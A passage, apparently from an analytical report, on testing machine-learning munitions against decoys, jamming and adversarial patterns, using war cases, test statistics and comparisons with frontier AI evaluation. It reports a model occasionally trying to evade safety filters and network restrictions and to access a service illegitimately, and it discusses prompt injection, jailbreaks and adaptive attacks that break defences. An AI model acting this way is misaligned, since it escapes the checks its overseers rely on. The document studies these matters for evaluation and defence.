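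The best digital pattern may not be the best one outdoors, as Du and colleagues found with their strips. Testers should therefore print several of the leading designs, including some that cover the whole vehicle, and optimise them on pictures of the test site. This imitates an enemy who knows its own ground. For the flights:

- Each painted launcher needs two companions, one bare and one with an ordinary pattern of the same size. With FCOS, an ordinary decal accounted for 4.9 of the 5.3 percentage points.
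- Testers should record how many pixels wide the launcher appears, as well as the munition's height, because a longer lens can make a pattern visible again from further away.
- The red team should work at several levels of access. A munition built on a public model such as YOLOv5 gives an enemy a head start even if no munition is ever captured.
- Several different vehicles are better than many photographs of one. Shrestha and colleagues had only three vehicles for their final tests, which left wide margins of error, and they estimate that confirming a success rate of about 12% would take around 100 pairs of photographs.
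- Any defence needs a second test without an attack, on real launchers and civilian lorries, since a defence, like retraining, can make the model accept more lorries.

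## What wars have shown about decoys and spoofing

Combat can show whether test results hold up when the enemy, rather than the tester, chooses the tricks, though the records are patchy and the people who keep them often have reasons to exaggerate. Two well-documented older cases, from Kosovo and Iraq, involved no machine learning. They are still relevant because they show how badly attackers can miscount their hits and how an army can leave a known fault unrepaired, which are problems a learned model would not solve.

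### Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia in spring 1999 to drive its forces out of Kosovo. In an account published by NDU Press (2019), an attack pilot recalls flying above 10,000 feet (about 3,000 metres) to avoid anti-aircraft guns and shoulder-launched missiles. Serbian armour was hard to find from that height, and the pilot saw more and more decoys as the war went on. The Independent's *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* describes some of the methods the Serbs used to deceive NATO.

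After the war, investigators searched Kosovo for wrecked equipment. *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report*, from the US news programme Democracy Now!, compares the claims of General Henry Shelton, then the most senior US officer, with an Air Force document that Newsweek had obtained.

| Equipment | Shelton's claim | Verified in the leaked document |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | Around 120 | 14 |
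| Armoured personnel carriers | About 220 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | Up to 450 | 20 |

Dejevsky (2000), in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*, reports that the same document recorded 58 accurate strikes, compared with the 744 that NATO had "confirmed".

The Air Force's defenders dispute what these figures mean. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue*, nobody suppressed a report, and Newsweek had only a working draft of one part of the study. The magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* identifies that part as the volume on mobile targets, with data collected in July 1999. The investigators examined equipment still in Kosovo, so they would have missed any wrecks the Serbs had taken home. However, a reporter for The Independent who drove 400 miles through heavily bombed areas just after the war saw only four damaged army trucks, two abandoned lorries and a destroyed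 jeep. The true number of tanks destroyed is probably between 14 and 120.

Decoys account for an unknown part of the gap, since some bombs missed and different pilots may have claimed the same tank. It is also unclear how much prewar testing covered decoys seen from that height. An ordinary bombing trial measures how close a bomb falls to the aim point, so it would not reveal that pilots were aiming at decoys.

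If the draft was right, fewer than one in ten of the "confirmed" hits would have been good examples for retraining a target recognition model.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Patriot air-defence system was assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against missiles that home in on radars, but had no general role against aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and succeeded against at least eight.

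Patriots also fired on two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile attacking its radar and the other as a ballistic missile. A U.S. Army Research Laboratory assessment put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, which matches two out of eleven. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they believed was an enemy one.

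The board did not blame Iraqi deception for any of these incidents. It found three main faults:

- The radio system that aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly "performed very poorly".
- Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's software worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust it. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

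The board had seen the same poor identification performance in many earlier exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The Army also warned, in a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that too few aircraft had been identified in tests and exercises in the region. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational test office, told the magazine that joint tests had found related communications problems as far back as the early 1990s.

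An affordable exercise would probably not have reproduced the shootdowns, which happened only twice in about 41,000 flights. But the identification system failed much more often than that, and testers measured its failure rate. The results were a useful warning, and the Army fielded the system without acting on them.

In 2005 DOT&E wrote that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators that load it with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. The same reasoning applies to a munition that hunts missile launchers. If it passes 4,000 lorries for every launcher and mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher, it will accept four lorries as targets for every launcher it meets. The same model would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of lorries and launchers.

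### Satellite-guided weapons in Ukraine

Published figures from Ukraine show how satellite-guided weapons performed as Russia kept improving its jamming. The Washington Post obtained confidential assessments that the Ukrainian military wrote between autumn 2023 and April 2024, and interviewed officials who hoped publicity would bring upgrades. These officials had a reason to stress failures, but the assessments also record some successes.

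| Weapon | Reported results |
|---|---|
| Excalibur artillery shell | Over 50% hit their targets in early 2023, and under 10% some months later |
| JDAM, a guidance kit for bombs | Within weeks of its introduction, bombs were missing by 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres, though over 60% hit for much of 2023 |
| Guided rockets from HIMARS launchers | Jamming can make them miss by 15 metres or more |
| GBU-39, a small glide bomb | Nearly 90% of bombs dropped from aircraft hit |
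| Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile | Less affected by jamming, because it also compares the terrain below with a stored map |

These weapons do not use machine learning to recognise targets, but a munition that does would have the same trouble if it relied on the same signals to reach the search area. Storm Shadow's result gives some support to the V2U's method of comparing camera images with stored terrain.

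The Excalibur shell is the best comparison between tests and combat, because the US Army had tested it under jamming. DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1* reports that in trials in Arizona in early 2014, the shell met its 10-metre accuracy requirement with or without jamming, and half of all shells landed within 2 metres of the target. An earlier DOT&E report, *Excalibur*, found that the previous version could also meet its requirements "against countermeasured targets" if its crew knew the target's exact location.

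Some of the difference may have causes other than jamming. It is unclear which version Ukraine received. Crews had to do time-consuming calculations and programming before firing, so they may have caused some of the misses. According to the assessment, crews also fired far fewer shells later in the study, and nobody observed where many of them landed, so the figure of under 10% is uncertain.

Even so, a drop from over half to under a tenth within months is hard to explain unless the enemy changed something, and the assessment attributed it to Russian jamming. Neither test report gives the number or power of the jammers, and DOT&E has since acknowledged that test ranges cannot fully reproduce the jammers of major rivals. Most likely, the shell did resist the jamming in the Arizona tests, but Russia's jamming was stronger.

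The use of JDAM in Ukraine shows how quickly each side can respond. Ukraine first used it in February 2023, and its accuracy fell within weeks. The United States and the manufacturers delivered improved guidance in May. Russia then stepped up its countermeasures, and the hit rate was lowest in July. The improved guidance was useful, but a test report written in May would have been out of date by July.

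*Jamming JDAM*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, cites public figures that put the bomb within 5 metres of its target with a satellite signal and within 30 metres without one. Losing the signal should therefore add about 25 metres to a miss, not a kilometre. The largest misses may have come from false signals, or from a bomb that started with the wrong position because jammers had also disrupted the aircraft's navigation. The Ukrainian assessments, as the newspaper reported them, attribute the misses to jamming in general and do not count spoofing separately. A tester who only switched off the signal would not have found whatever caused these errors.

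Some commanders responded by returning to simpler weapons. Ukraine asked for unguided M26 rockets, which have no signal to jam. In May 2024 General Darryl Williams, who commanded US Army forces in Europe and Africa, told an artillery conference that massed cannon fire was still the best solution under electronic warfare, Breaking Defense reported. Unguided fire usually takes more ammunition and spreads it over a wider area, so using it to avoid jamming may endanger nearby civilians.

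### Dummy launchers and decoy drones

Ukraine has also used many physical decoys. Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024) describes the volunteers and defence firms that build them. Their decoys range from a $30 imitation of the Stugna anti-tank missile launcher to HIMARS copies that are supposedly indistinguishable from the real thing. That claim comes from an article about the makers, which does not establish how often the decoys fooled Russian forces. Toroi (2024), in *The Persistent Effectiveness of Decoys in Land Forces’ Operations*, a paper from Romania's National Defence University, argues that decoys still work even though drones now watch so much of the battlefield.

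How much money a decoy saves depends on what the enemy fires at it. By CSIS's figures, Russia's Lancet munition costs about $50,000, more than 1,600 times the price of the imitation Stugna. A basic Molniya drone started at around $300, only ten times the decoy's price. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. As cheap drones replace expensive ones, an attacker can afford to waste more of them on decoys.

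Cheap drones that resemble attack drones can also serve as decoys, drawing fire from air defences and leaving them with less ammunition for the next real attack. Software that recognised these decoys could save ammunition by ignoring them, as long as they were harmless. However, the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 8, 2026* (2026) describes a decoy drone that exploded in Bulgaria. The country's defence minister said it had carried a significant amount of explosives, and it was unclear why. If armies start arming their decoys, air-defence testers will have to count it as a possible failure when the software correctly labels a drone a decoy and ignores it.

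### Machine-learning guidance in use

Most drones sold as AI weapons in Ukraine automate only part of an attack. According to CSIS, Ukrainian systems may operate without direct human control, but they typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own. A common function is terminal guidance, in which software takes over from the pilot for the final approach, as in the basic Molniya.

Early results were mixed. The Institute for the Study of War describes a video from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Other videos showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but not attacking camouflaged targets. In May 2025, after almost two years of testing, a Ukrainian manufacturer said the technology was still "raw". It said the technology worked normally on fixed-wing drones that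 fly longer distances, but small front-line drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away. This account is fairly credible, since manufacturers rarely criticise their own products.

Both armies meanwhile bought large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, which an enemy cannot jam. This suggests commanders trusted a pilot with a cable more than the software. The software has had more than a year to improve since. LB.ua's Ukrainian interview *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("Stopping development is already impossible", 2026) cites soldiers who have used the Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. The drone can reportedly pick out a target and lock on to it with or without a pilot, even under jamming. This claim rests on users' accounts, and the interview gives no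 hit rate.

Close examination by specialists can cast doubt on manufacturers' claims. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet munition, has credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied video of one such strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person steering than software. They have reasons to play down Russian technology, but anyone with the video can check their argument.

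#### What is known about the V2U

Many of the claims about the V2U come from Ukraine's military intelligence service, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) presents them as unconfirmed. Wreckage is good evidence of which parts a drone carried but weaker evidence of what its software did on a particular flight.

In the May 2025 attack on vehicles and civilians, seven V2Us circled before striking, which CSIS treats as autonomous target selection. But V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian intelligence indicated an operator could fly the drone by video, so a person may have chosen the targets in May. The case for autonomy is much stronger for the V2Us without modems that Ukraine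 recovered that autumn.

Calibre Defence considers it very achievable for such a drone to recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, because they look so different from anything else it is likely to see. Their distinctive shapes also help decoy makers, who can copy a howitzer's shape in plywood. Civilian vehicles carrying soldiers would be much harder to identify unless the drone saw people in uniform getting in.

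#### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. An operator picks the target for the basic Molniya, but this drone was a different version. Experts believe these were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

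Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, lists the evidence. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six transmitted no radio signals. Ukrainian experts could read the computer's contents because they were not encrypted. They found terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, although the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Most of this evidence came through Ukrainian officials, but the pieces are consistent with each other.

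An operator had apparently sent the drone to the petrol station and left it to choose its final target there. Its makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. According to The Insider, it failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

Nobody seems to have deceived this drone. Its steering failed, and with better steering it would have attacked fuel tanks at a petrol station where civilians were present. A test with decoys would have revealed neither problem. A legal reviewer who saw the list of targets could have objected before the drone flew.

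Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukraine is also testing AI in Russian-occupied Crimea that selects targets on its own. Meduza reported in August that there were no known deaths from those attacks. No one has yet published independent figures on how often any of these drones attack decoys.

### What caused the failures

| Case | Main cause | Did earlier tests cover it? | Quality of the evidence |
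|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1999 | Decoys, misses and miscounting, in unknown proportions | Unclear | A search on the ground, but the leaked figures come from a disputed draft |
| Patriot, 2003 | Faulty identification equipment, training and procedure | Yes, and they exposed the identification fault | An official inquiry |
| Excalibur, 2023 | Jamming | Yes, and the shell passed | Official tests, but leaked combat figures with gaps |
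| JDAM, 2023 | Jamming, and possibly false signals | Unclear | Leaked combat figures |
| Lancet-3, 2024 | A tracking error, with no known deception | Unknown | One video |
| Molniya, July 2026 | A steering error and the choice of target | Unknown | Wreckage that Ukrainian experts examined |

None of these failures is known to have come from a computed adversarial pattern. That fits RAND's view that an enemy may do better with simpler methods.

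However, Ukraine may now have a Russian recognition model to design patterns against, because experts who could read the code in the Zaporizhzhia drones could probably extract the model too. If Ukraine were designing such patterns, it would have good reason to keep them secret.

Secrecy distorts the record on ordinary decoys too. An army whose decoys are working has reason to keep quiet so that the enemy keeps shooting at them, and decoys that fool nobody are rarely worth reporting. Sometimes outsiders learn only that a decoy was there. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) presents wreckage as the clearest evidence yet that US forces have been flying ADM-160 decoys, which imitate aircraft on radar, in the fighting with Iran. The wreckage cannot show whether Iranian air defences mistook the decoy for a real aircraft.

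Missed targets are even less likely to become public, because the attacker seldom learns of them. The public record therefore probably understates how often camouflage works. It contains no cases of adversarial patterns, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has used them.

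## What a finite test can prove against an enemy who adapts

More trials of the Excalibur shell in Arizona would probably not have predicted its poor results in Ukraine, because they would have used the same jammers as the earlier trials. Statistics can show how reliable a weapon with a clean test record is likely to be, but only in conditions like those in the test.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose testers fly the munition n times and it never attacks the wrong object. Its true error rate, p, may still be above zero. If the flights are independent, the chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually look for the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

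(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a munition completes 300 test flights without a mistake, testers can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. After 3,000 such flights, they can say it is below 0.1%. The 95% means that a munition with an error rate of 1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of completing 300 flights without a mistake.

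Specialists in drug safety use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups, where the limits are weaker because there are fewer subjects. The 12-run test plan described earlier has 120 flights. If all were completed without a failure, the limit would be 2.5% for the whole plan, 9.5% for each decoy setting (30 flights) and 26% for each combination (10 flights).

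Even a good munition, with a true error rate of 0.5%, has only a 22% chance of making no mistakes in 300 flights. A single mistake raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and testers would then need 473 flights in total, with no further mistakes, to bring it back to 1%.

The flights also have to be independent and typical of how forces will use the weapon. Flying past the same plywood launcher 300 times on one sunny morning provides little more evidence than flying past it once.

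### What the flights cost and what simulation adds

If the munition cost $50,000, about the price of a Lancet, 300 live shots would use $15 million of munitions and 3,000 would use $150 million. At ten shots a day, the larger test would take 300 days. Reusable aircraft carrying the same software can replace many of the shots, but they still need crews, fuel and range time. After engineers retrain the model, testers have to either argue that it is similar enough to the old version for the earlier flights to count, or start the test over.

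Simulated flights cost almost nothing. After 100,000 clean ones, the 3/n rule gives a limit of 0.003%, but that is a limit on errors in the simulator. To say anything about the real munition, testers also need to know how often the simulator is wrong:

real error rate ≤ simulated error rate + rate at which simulation and reality disagree

Suppose testers repeat 300 of the simulated flights with the real munition, and the results match every time. By the same rule, the simulator and the munition could still disagree on up to 1% of flights, so the limit on the real error rate is also about 1%, even if testers run the simulator a million times.

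Simulation is more useful for finding the conditions in which the munition fails. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems estimates that such a system could easily face billions or trillions of different scenarios. A simulator can search a large sample of these, though no test range could cover them all. The department's Manual 5000.101 also calls for simulating rare and dangerous conditions, such as a launcher parked beside a school. The guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live tests and warns against relying on it too heavily.

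The guidebook also recommends Bayesian methods, which let testers combine new results with what they already believe. If they treat earlier trials as equivalent to 200 clean flights, they need only 100 more to reach the 1% limit. This is reasonable for a part such as the motor, which works the same way whatever the enemy does. For target recognition, counting the earlier trials assumes that the enemy's decoys have not changed. If they have, only the 100 new flights count, and the limit is 3%.

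### When the enemy chooses the conditions

Suppose the munition makes a wrong attack in 1% of ordinary scenes and 40% of scenes with decoys. If m is the share of scenes that contain decoys, its overall error rate is

(1 − m) × 1% + m × 40%

| Share of scenes with decoys | Errors in ordinary scenes | Errors in decoy scenes | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the test) | 0.95% | 2% | 2.95% |
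| 20% | 0.8% | 8% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 20% | 20.5% |
| 80% (the battle) | 0.2% | 32% | 32.2% |

The testers report a mistake rate of 2.95%. The enemy then puts decoys in 80% of scenes, and the munition makes about 11 times as many mistakes, although neither the munition nor the decoys have changed. A bigger test would not have revealed this risk. With 10,000 scenes, the testers could have estimated the rate at between about 2.6% and 3.3%, but only for the tested mix of scenes with and without decoys, which the enemy has no reason to keep.

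Testers can deal with this by reporting the two rates separately. A commander who expects decoys in half of all scenes can then calculate an overall rate of 20.5%. The overall rate can't exceed 40%, the higher of the two, for any mixture of these two kinds of scene, so the commander can plan for 40% without guessing how often the enemy will use decoys.

That ceiling no longer holds if the enemy invents a third kind of scene, for example by parking heated decoys among burning vehicles. The test contains no such scenes, so n is 0. Since (1 − p)^0 equals 1 whatever p is, the data do not rule out even a 100% error rate in such scenes. An independent test set with unfamiliar decoys gives some idea of how the model handles novelty, but the testers chose those decoys, and the enemy will look for ones that work better.

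### Alternatives to an average

#### The worst case for each scene

Suppose testers try two decoys in ten scenes. The munition attacks decoy A in three scenes and decoy B in three others, so each decoy has a success rate of 30%. An enemy who knows which decoy works in which scene succeeds in six of the ten. For the same reason, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that researchers score each image by the attack that works best on it.

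Averages can also hide differences between defences. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared defences against patches that were digitally added to photographs to hide people from detectors. On a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means that the detectors still found more of the people, the average without any defence was 31.

| Defence | Average score | Lowest score |
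|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 |

The top three are almost equal on average, but up to 15 points apart in the worst case. A buyer who saw only the averages could easily pick the wrong one.

#### A separate result for each countermeasure

The same benchmark shows why a tester should list countermeasures one by one. SAC scored between 52 and 70 against five kinds of patch, but only 4 against a sixth. After retraining on a more varied collection that excluded the sixth kind, SAC scored 71 against that kind. The same retraining raised the score of another defence, Adyolo, only from 18 to 22. More varied training can therefore help against a trick missing from the training data, but engineers have to measure whether it did.

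Under the 3/n rule, testers need 300 error-free trials to claim an error rate below 1%, so making that claim separately for each of 12 decoy types takes 3,600 trials.

#### Error as a function of the attacker's effort

A red team searches for failures instead of sampling conditions at random, so the 3/n rule does not apply to its results. If it finds nothing, testers can report only that this team failed with the time, money and information it had. Those limits are the team's budget, and the result means little without them. Testing at several budgets is more informative. With invented figures, a report on the munition might contain this table:

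| What the red team had | Share of its decoys that the munition attacked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decoys, no chance to adjust them | 5% |
| One week of seeing which decoys drew fire | 15% |
| Three months of the same | 30% |
| Three months and a copy of the model | 60% |

A commander can compare these rows with the enemy's situation. If engineers correct the model every two weeks, an enemy without a copy of it may never have three months to work against the same version. If the enemy has recovered an intact munition, the last row is the one to plan for.

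*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) takes this approach to nine defences for image classifiers, measuring each against attackers of increasing strength. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of protections for language models, sets a good example in reporting. Each of its results comes from an attacker who knew the defence, except those for one defence that the researchers say they lacked the resources to test this way.

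A low success rate can be misleading if the enemy can keep trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which attackers tried to make AI agents follow instructions hidden in material the agents read. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, but against every model the number of successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, 500 attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. At that rate, an enemy who tried 500 decoy designs against the munition would probably find one that works, and could build hundreds of copies.

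#### Formal guarantees

Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every case within a set of assumptions, so it avoids the problem of sampling. Engineers might prove, for example, that the munition's software never starts an attack when its calculated position is outside the permitted area. Such a proof would rule out a class of programming errors. But a false satellite signal makes the calculated position wrong, and the munition could then attack a motorway without violating anything the engineers had proved. The Department of Defense's guidebook cautions that formal methods become expensive for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

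The proofs behind certified defences have similar limits. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that one common type typically covers only changes so small that a person would also miss somewhat larger ones. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, the two certified defences needed assumptions about the number and size of the patches. Under those assumptions, they scored about 70 with a single patch, while the best defences without a proof scored over 85. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack designed to break certified defences. Such an attack can succeed even if the proof is correct, by making changes the proof doesn't cover.

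### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Many defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err, looked strong until somebody designed an attack for them. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, because the attacker starts from the finished defence and looks for a way past it.

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting altered images. The following year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences accepted at a leading conference. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that they circumvented seven, while *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at eight.

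Researchers responded by trying adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing. This was an improvement, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past thirteen defences whose designers had tried such attacks. Croce and colleagues broke nine more in 2022. According to Carlini and colleagues, later analysis has shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences were ineffective.

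Defences for language models have done no better. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that in 2025 Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested, succeeding more than 50% of the time against each. Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), most of them more than 90% of the time. The designers of most of these defences originally reported that attackers almost never succeeded.

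How well a defence works can depend heavily on whether the attacker knows about it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tested two lightweight methods of cleaning up images before an AI agent reads them. The agent was right 40.0% of the time with one method and 39.6% with the other when attackers did not know about the cleaning, but only 8.3% and 12.1% when they did. The test was small, but the margins of error do not overlap.

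Researchers choose which defences to attack, so these counts do not show that nearly all defences fail. Carlini and colleagues note that breaking a single defence does not usually count as a publishable contribution. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) adds that an attack can succeed against one model in favourable conditions, while people expect a defence to work against everything. Most of the attacks also took place on a computer, and printed patterns often lose much of their effect outdoors. The record is stronger evidence about testing, because competent people tested their own defences, sometimes against attacks designed for them, and still overestimated how well those defences worked.

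In tests by Zheng and colleagues, attackers who knew how the defences worked easily bypassed SAC, while PAD remained relatively robust. But PAD takes about 30 seconds to process an image, and a munition flying at 120 kilometres per hour would travel a kilometre in that time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that lasting defences tend to rely on something the attacker cannot easily change. For the munition, this might be a radar track showing that a missile has just taken off from the launcher's position, since faking a launch is far harder than repainting a decoy.

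Finding these weaknesses may also be getting easier. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and need careful tuning to each defence. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that AI agents broke 37% of real-world defences without human help, and 87% of simplified ones written as exercises. Those agents used models now well behind the best, so current agents can probably do more. Red teams could use them to search more widely for weaknesses before a weapon enters service, and enemies could use them afterwards.

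### Certainty is not the standard

A defender of testing can fairly answer that no weapon would pass a test that had to cover everything an enemy might invent. Armies also rely on finite evidence when they field human pilots and older weapons, which enemies deceive too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experts can still consistently get round the safeguards on general-purpose AI models, but that developers have greatly increased the effort this takes. Making deception slow and expensive has some value for an army too, even if deception remains possible.

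#### Comparing the munition with people or older weapons

The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends measuring autonomous systems against human operators, but warns that suitable standards may not exist. Few armies are likely to know how often their drone pilots attack decoys, so testers would have to put the pilots through the same trial.

Suppose the munition and a group of pilots each face 200 scenes drawn at random from the same collection. The munition attacks decoys in 24 scenes (12%) and the pilots do so in 40 (20%). The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 15 points. The munition is probably better in these scenes, but perhaps only slightly.

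Comparing the munition with human pilots reduces one problem with testing, because decoys that are too easy are easy for both. The comparison can still be unfair. A decoy built to fool a person may not be the best one for fooling a model, so the red team needs the same time and money to work against each. Pilots can also learn about a new decoy over the radio the same afternoon, while the munition has to wait for an update. A fair trial would therefore run for several rounds and let both the pilots and the munition adapt between them.

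Such a comparison does not answer supporters of a ban, but it matters to a commander who will otherwise send the pilots.

#### Approving a limited use

Testers can also narrow the claim. The guidebook describes task-based certification, in which officials approve a system for particular tasks and add others as evidence accumulates. If all 120 flights in the 12-run plan took place over open ground in clear weather, against the same kinds of decoy, and none failed, the results would support a limit of 2.5% in those conditions, instead of 26% in each of 12 combinations.

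Even if a weapon is approved only for open ground in clear weather, the enemy can bring a new decoy there. When one appears, the approval should be suspended until testers have tried the weapon against it.

### What a careful test report could claim

With invented figures, the main findings of a report on the munition might read:

> In 300 independent flights over open ground in clear weather, with a true satellite signal and no decoys, version 4 of the software made no wrong attacks, so we are 95% confident that its error rate in those conditions is below 1%. A red team of six people, with a copy of the model and 30 days to adjust its decoys, got the munition to attack 14 of the last 40 decoys. A more capable enemy could do better. We did not test the munition in towns, in snow or against false satellite signals, and we make no claim about its performance in those conditions.

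## How frontier AI evaluation differs from weapons testing

Armed forces rarely publish test reports like the hypothetical one for the munition. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, publish a similar report, called a system card, with each major release. It describes how the company tested the model, what the model can do and which safeguards it has.

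Weapons testers want to know whether a weapon still works when an enemy tries to deceive it. Frontier AI evaluators mostly want to know how much harm a model could do, whether because a user asks for it or because the model does something its developer did not intend. In frontier evaluation, the nearest equivalent to a decoy is prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions to mislead an AI agent.

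### One release from first test to monitoring

Anthropic released its Claude Opus 5 model on 24 July 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the company usually tests several snapshots of a model during training, then judges the version it plans to release. Its evidence on dangerous abilities includes automated tests, red-teaming by outside experts and uplift trials, which typically measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because refusals hide what a model can do.

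Anthropic compares the results with thresholds. For chemical and biological weapons, a model crosses the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the few specialists able to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one. It says it is difficult to be fully confident about the lower one, so it applies the protections for that threshold anyway.

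Evaluators then attack the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes separate tests for fixed jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety rules, and for attacks carried out over several turns of conversation. Anthropic's card includes prompt-injection tests with adaptive attackers.

Outside evaluators may also get the model before the public does. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such test. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received OpenAI's model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. Its main finding was that an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening once OpenAI's separate filters were off. Versions with all their safeguards on refused throughout, so the fault affected only one layer of protection. After SecureBio reported the fault,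 OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. SecureBio finished its report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the same model's ability to hack. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a company-style network with no planted way in and a security design that specialists had reviewed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs with its safeguards off. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, its true success rate on that network is above 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%, with 95% confidence. The runs are much weaker evidence of how it would do on other networks.

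OpenAI itself decided to release GPT-6.2 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI still released it, with safeguards. In this system, passing a threshold tends to determine which protections a model needs and does not necessarily prevent its public release.

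Monitoring starts before release, while the company's staff use the model. At Anthropic, it caught Opus 5 occasionally trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely trying to access a service illegitimately. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Monitoring can also miss things. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists in its *Updates* a three-week exercise in which two outside researchers attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

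### The same points side by side

| Point | An instance from frontier models | An instance from weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial effort | SecureBio found a weak safeguard, OpenAI changed the model and SecureBio tested it again | Testers in Alaska jammed and spoofed two prototype munitions, and both reportedly failed quickly |
| Tester access | SecureBio received a version with no biological safeguards | The end of a support contract disrupted DOT&E's access to test data for about two months |
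| Independence | Anthropic ran most of the tests of Opus 5 itself | DOT&E is separate from the weapon programmes, but the defence secretary cut it to 45 staff |
| Legal force | Anthropic has a compliance framework for Californian and EU rules, but outside assessors work by agreement | Congress created DOT&E by law, and Article 36 binds the parties to Additional Protocol I |
| Publication | The card for Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages | DOT&E published whether the Excalibur shell met its requirement, but not the strength of the jammers |
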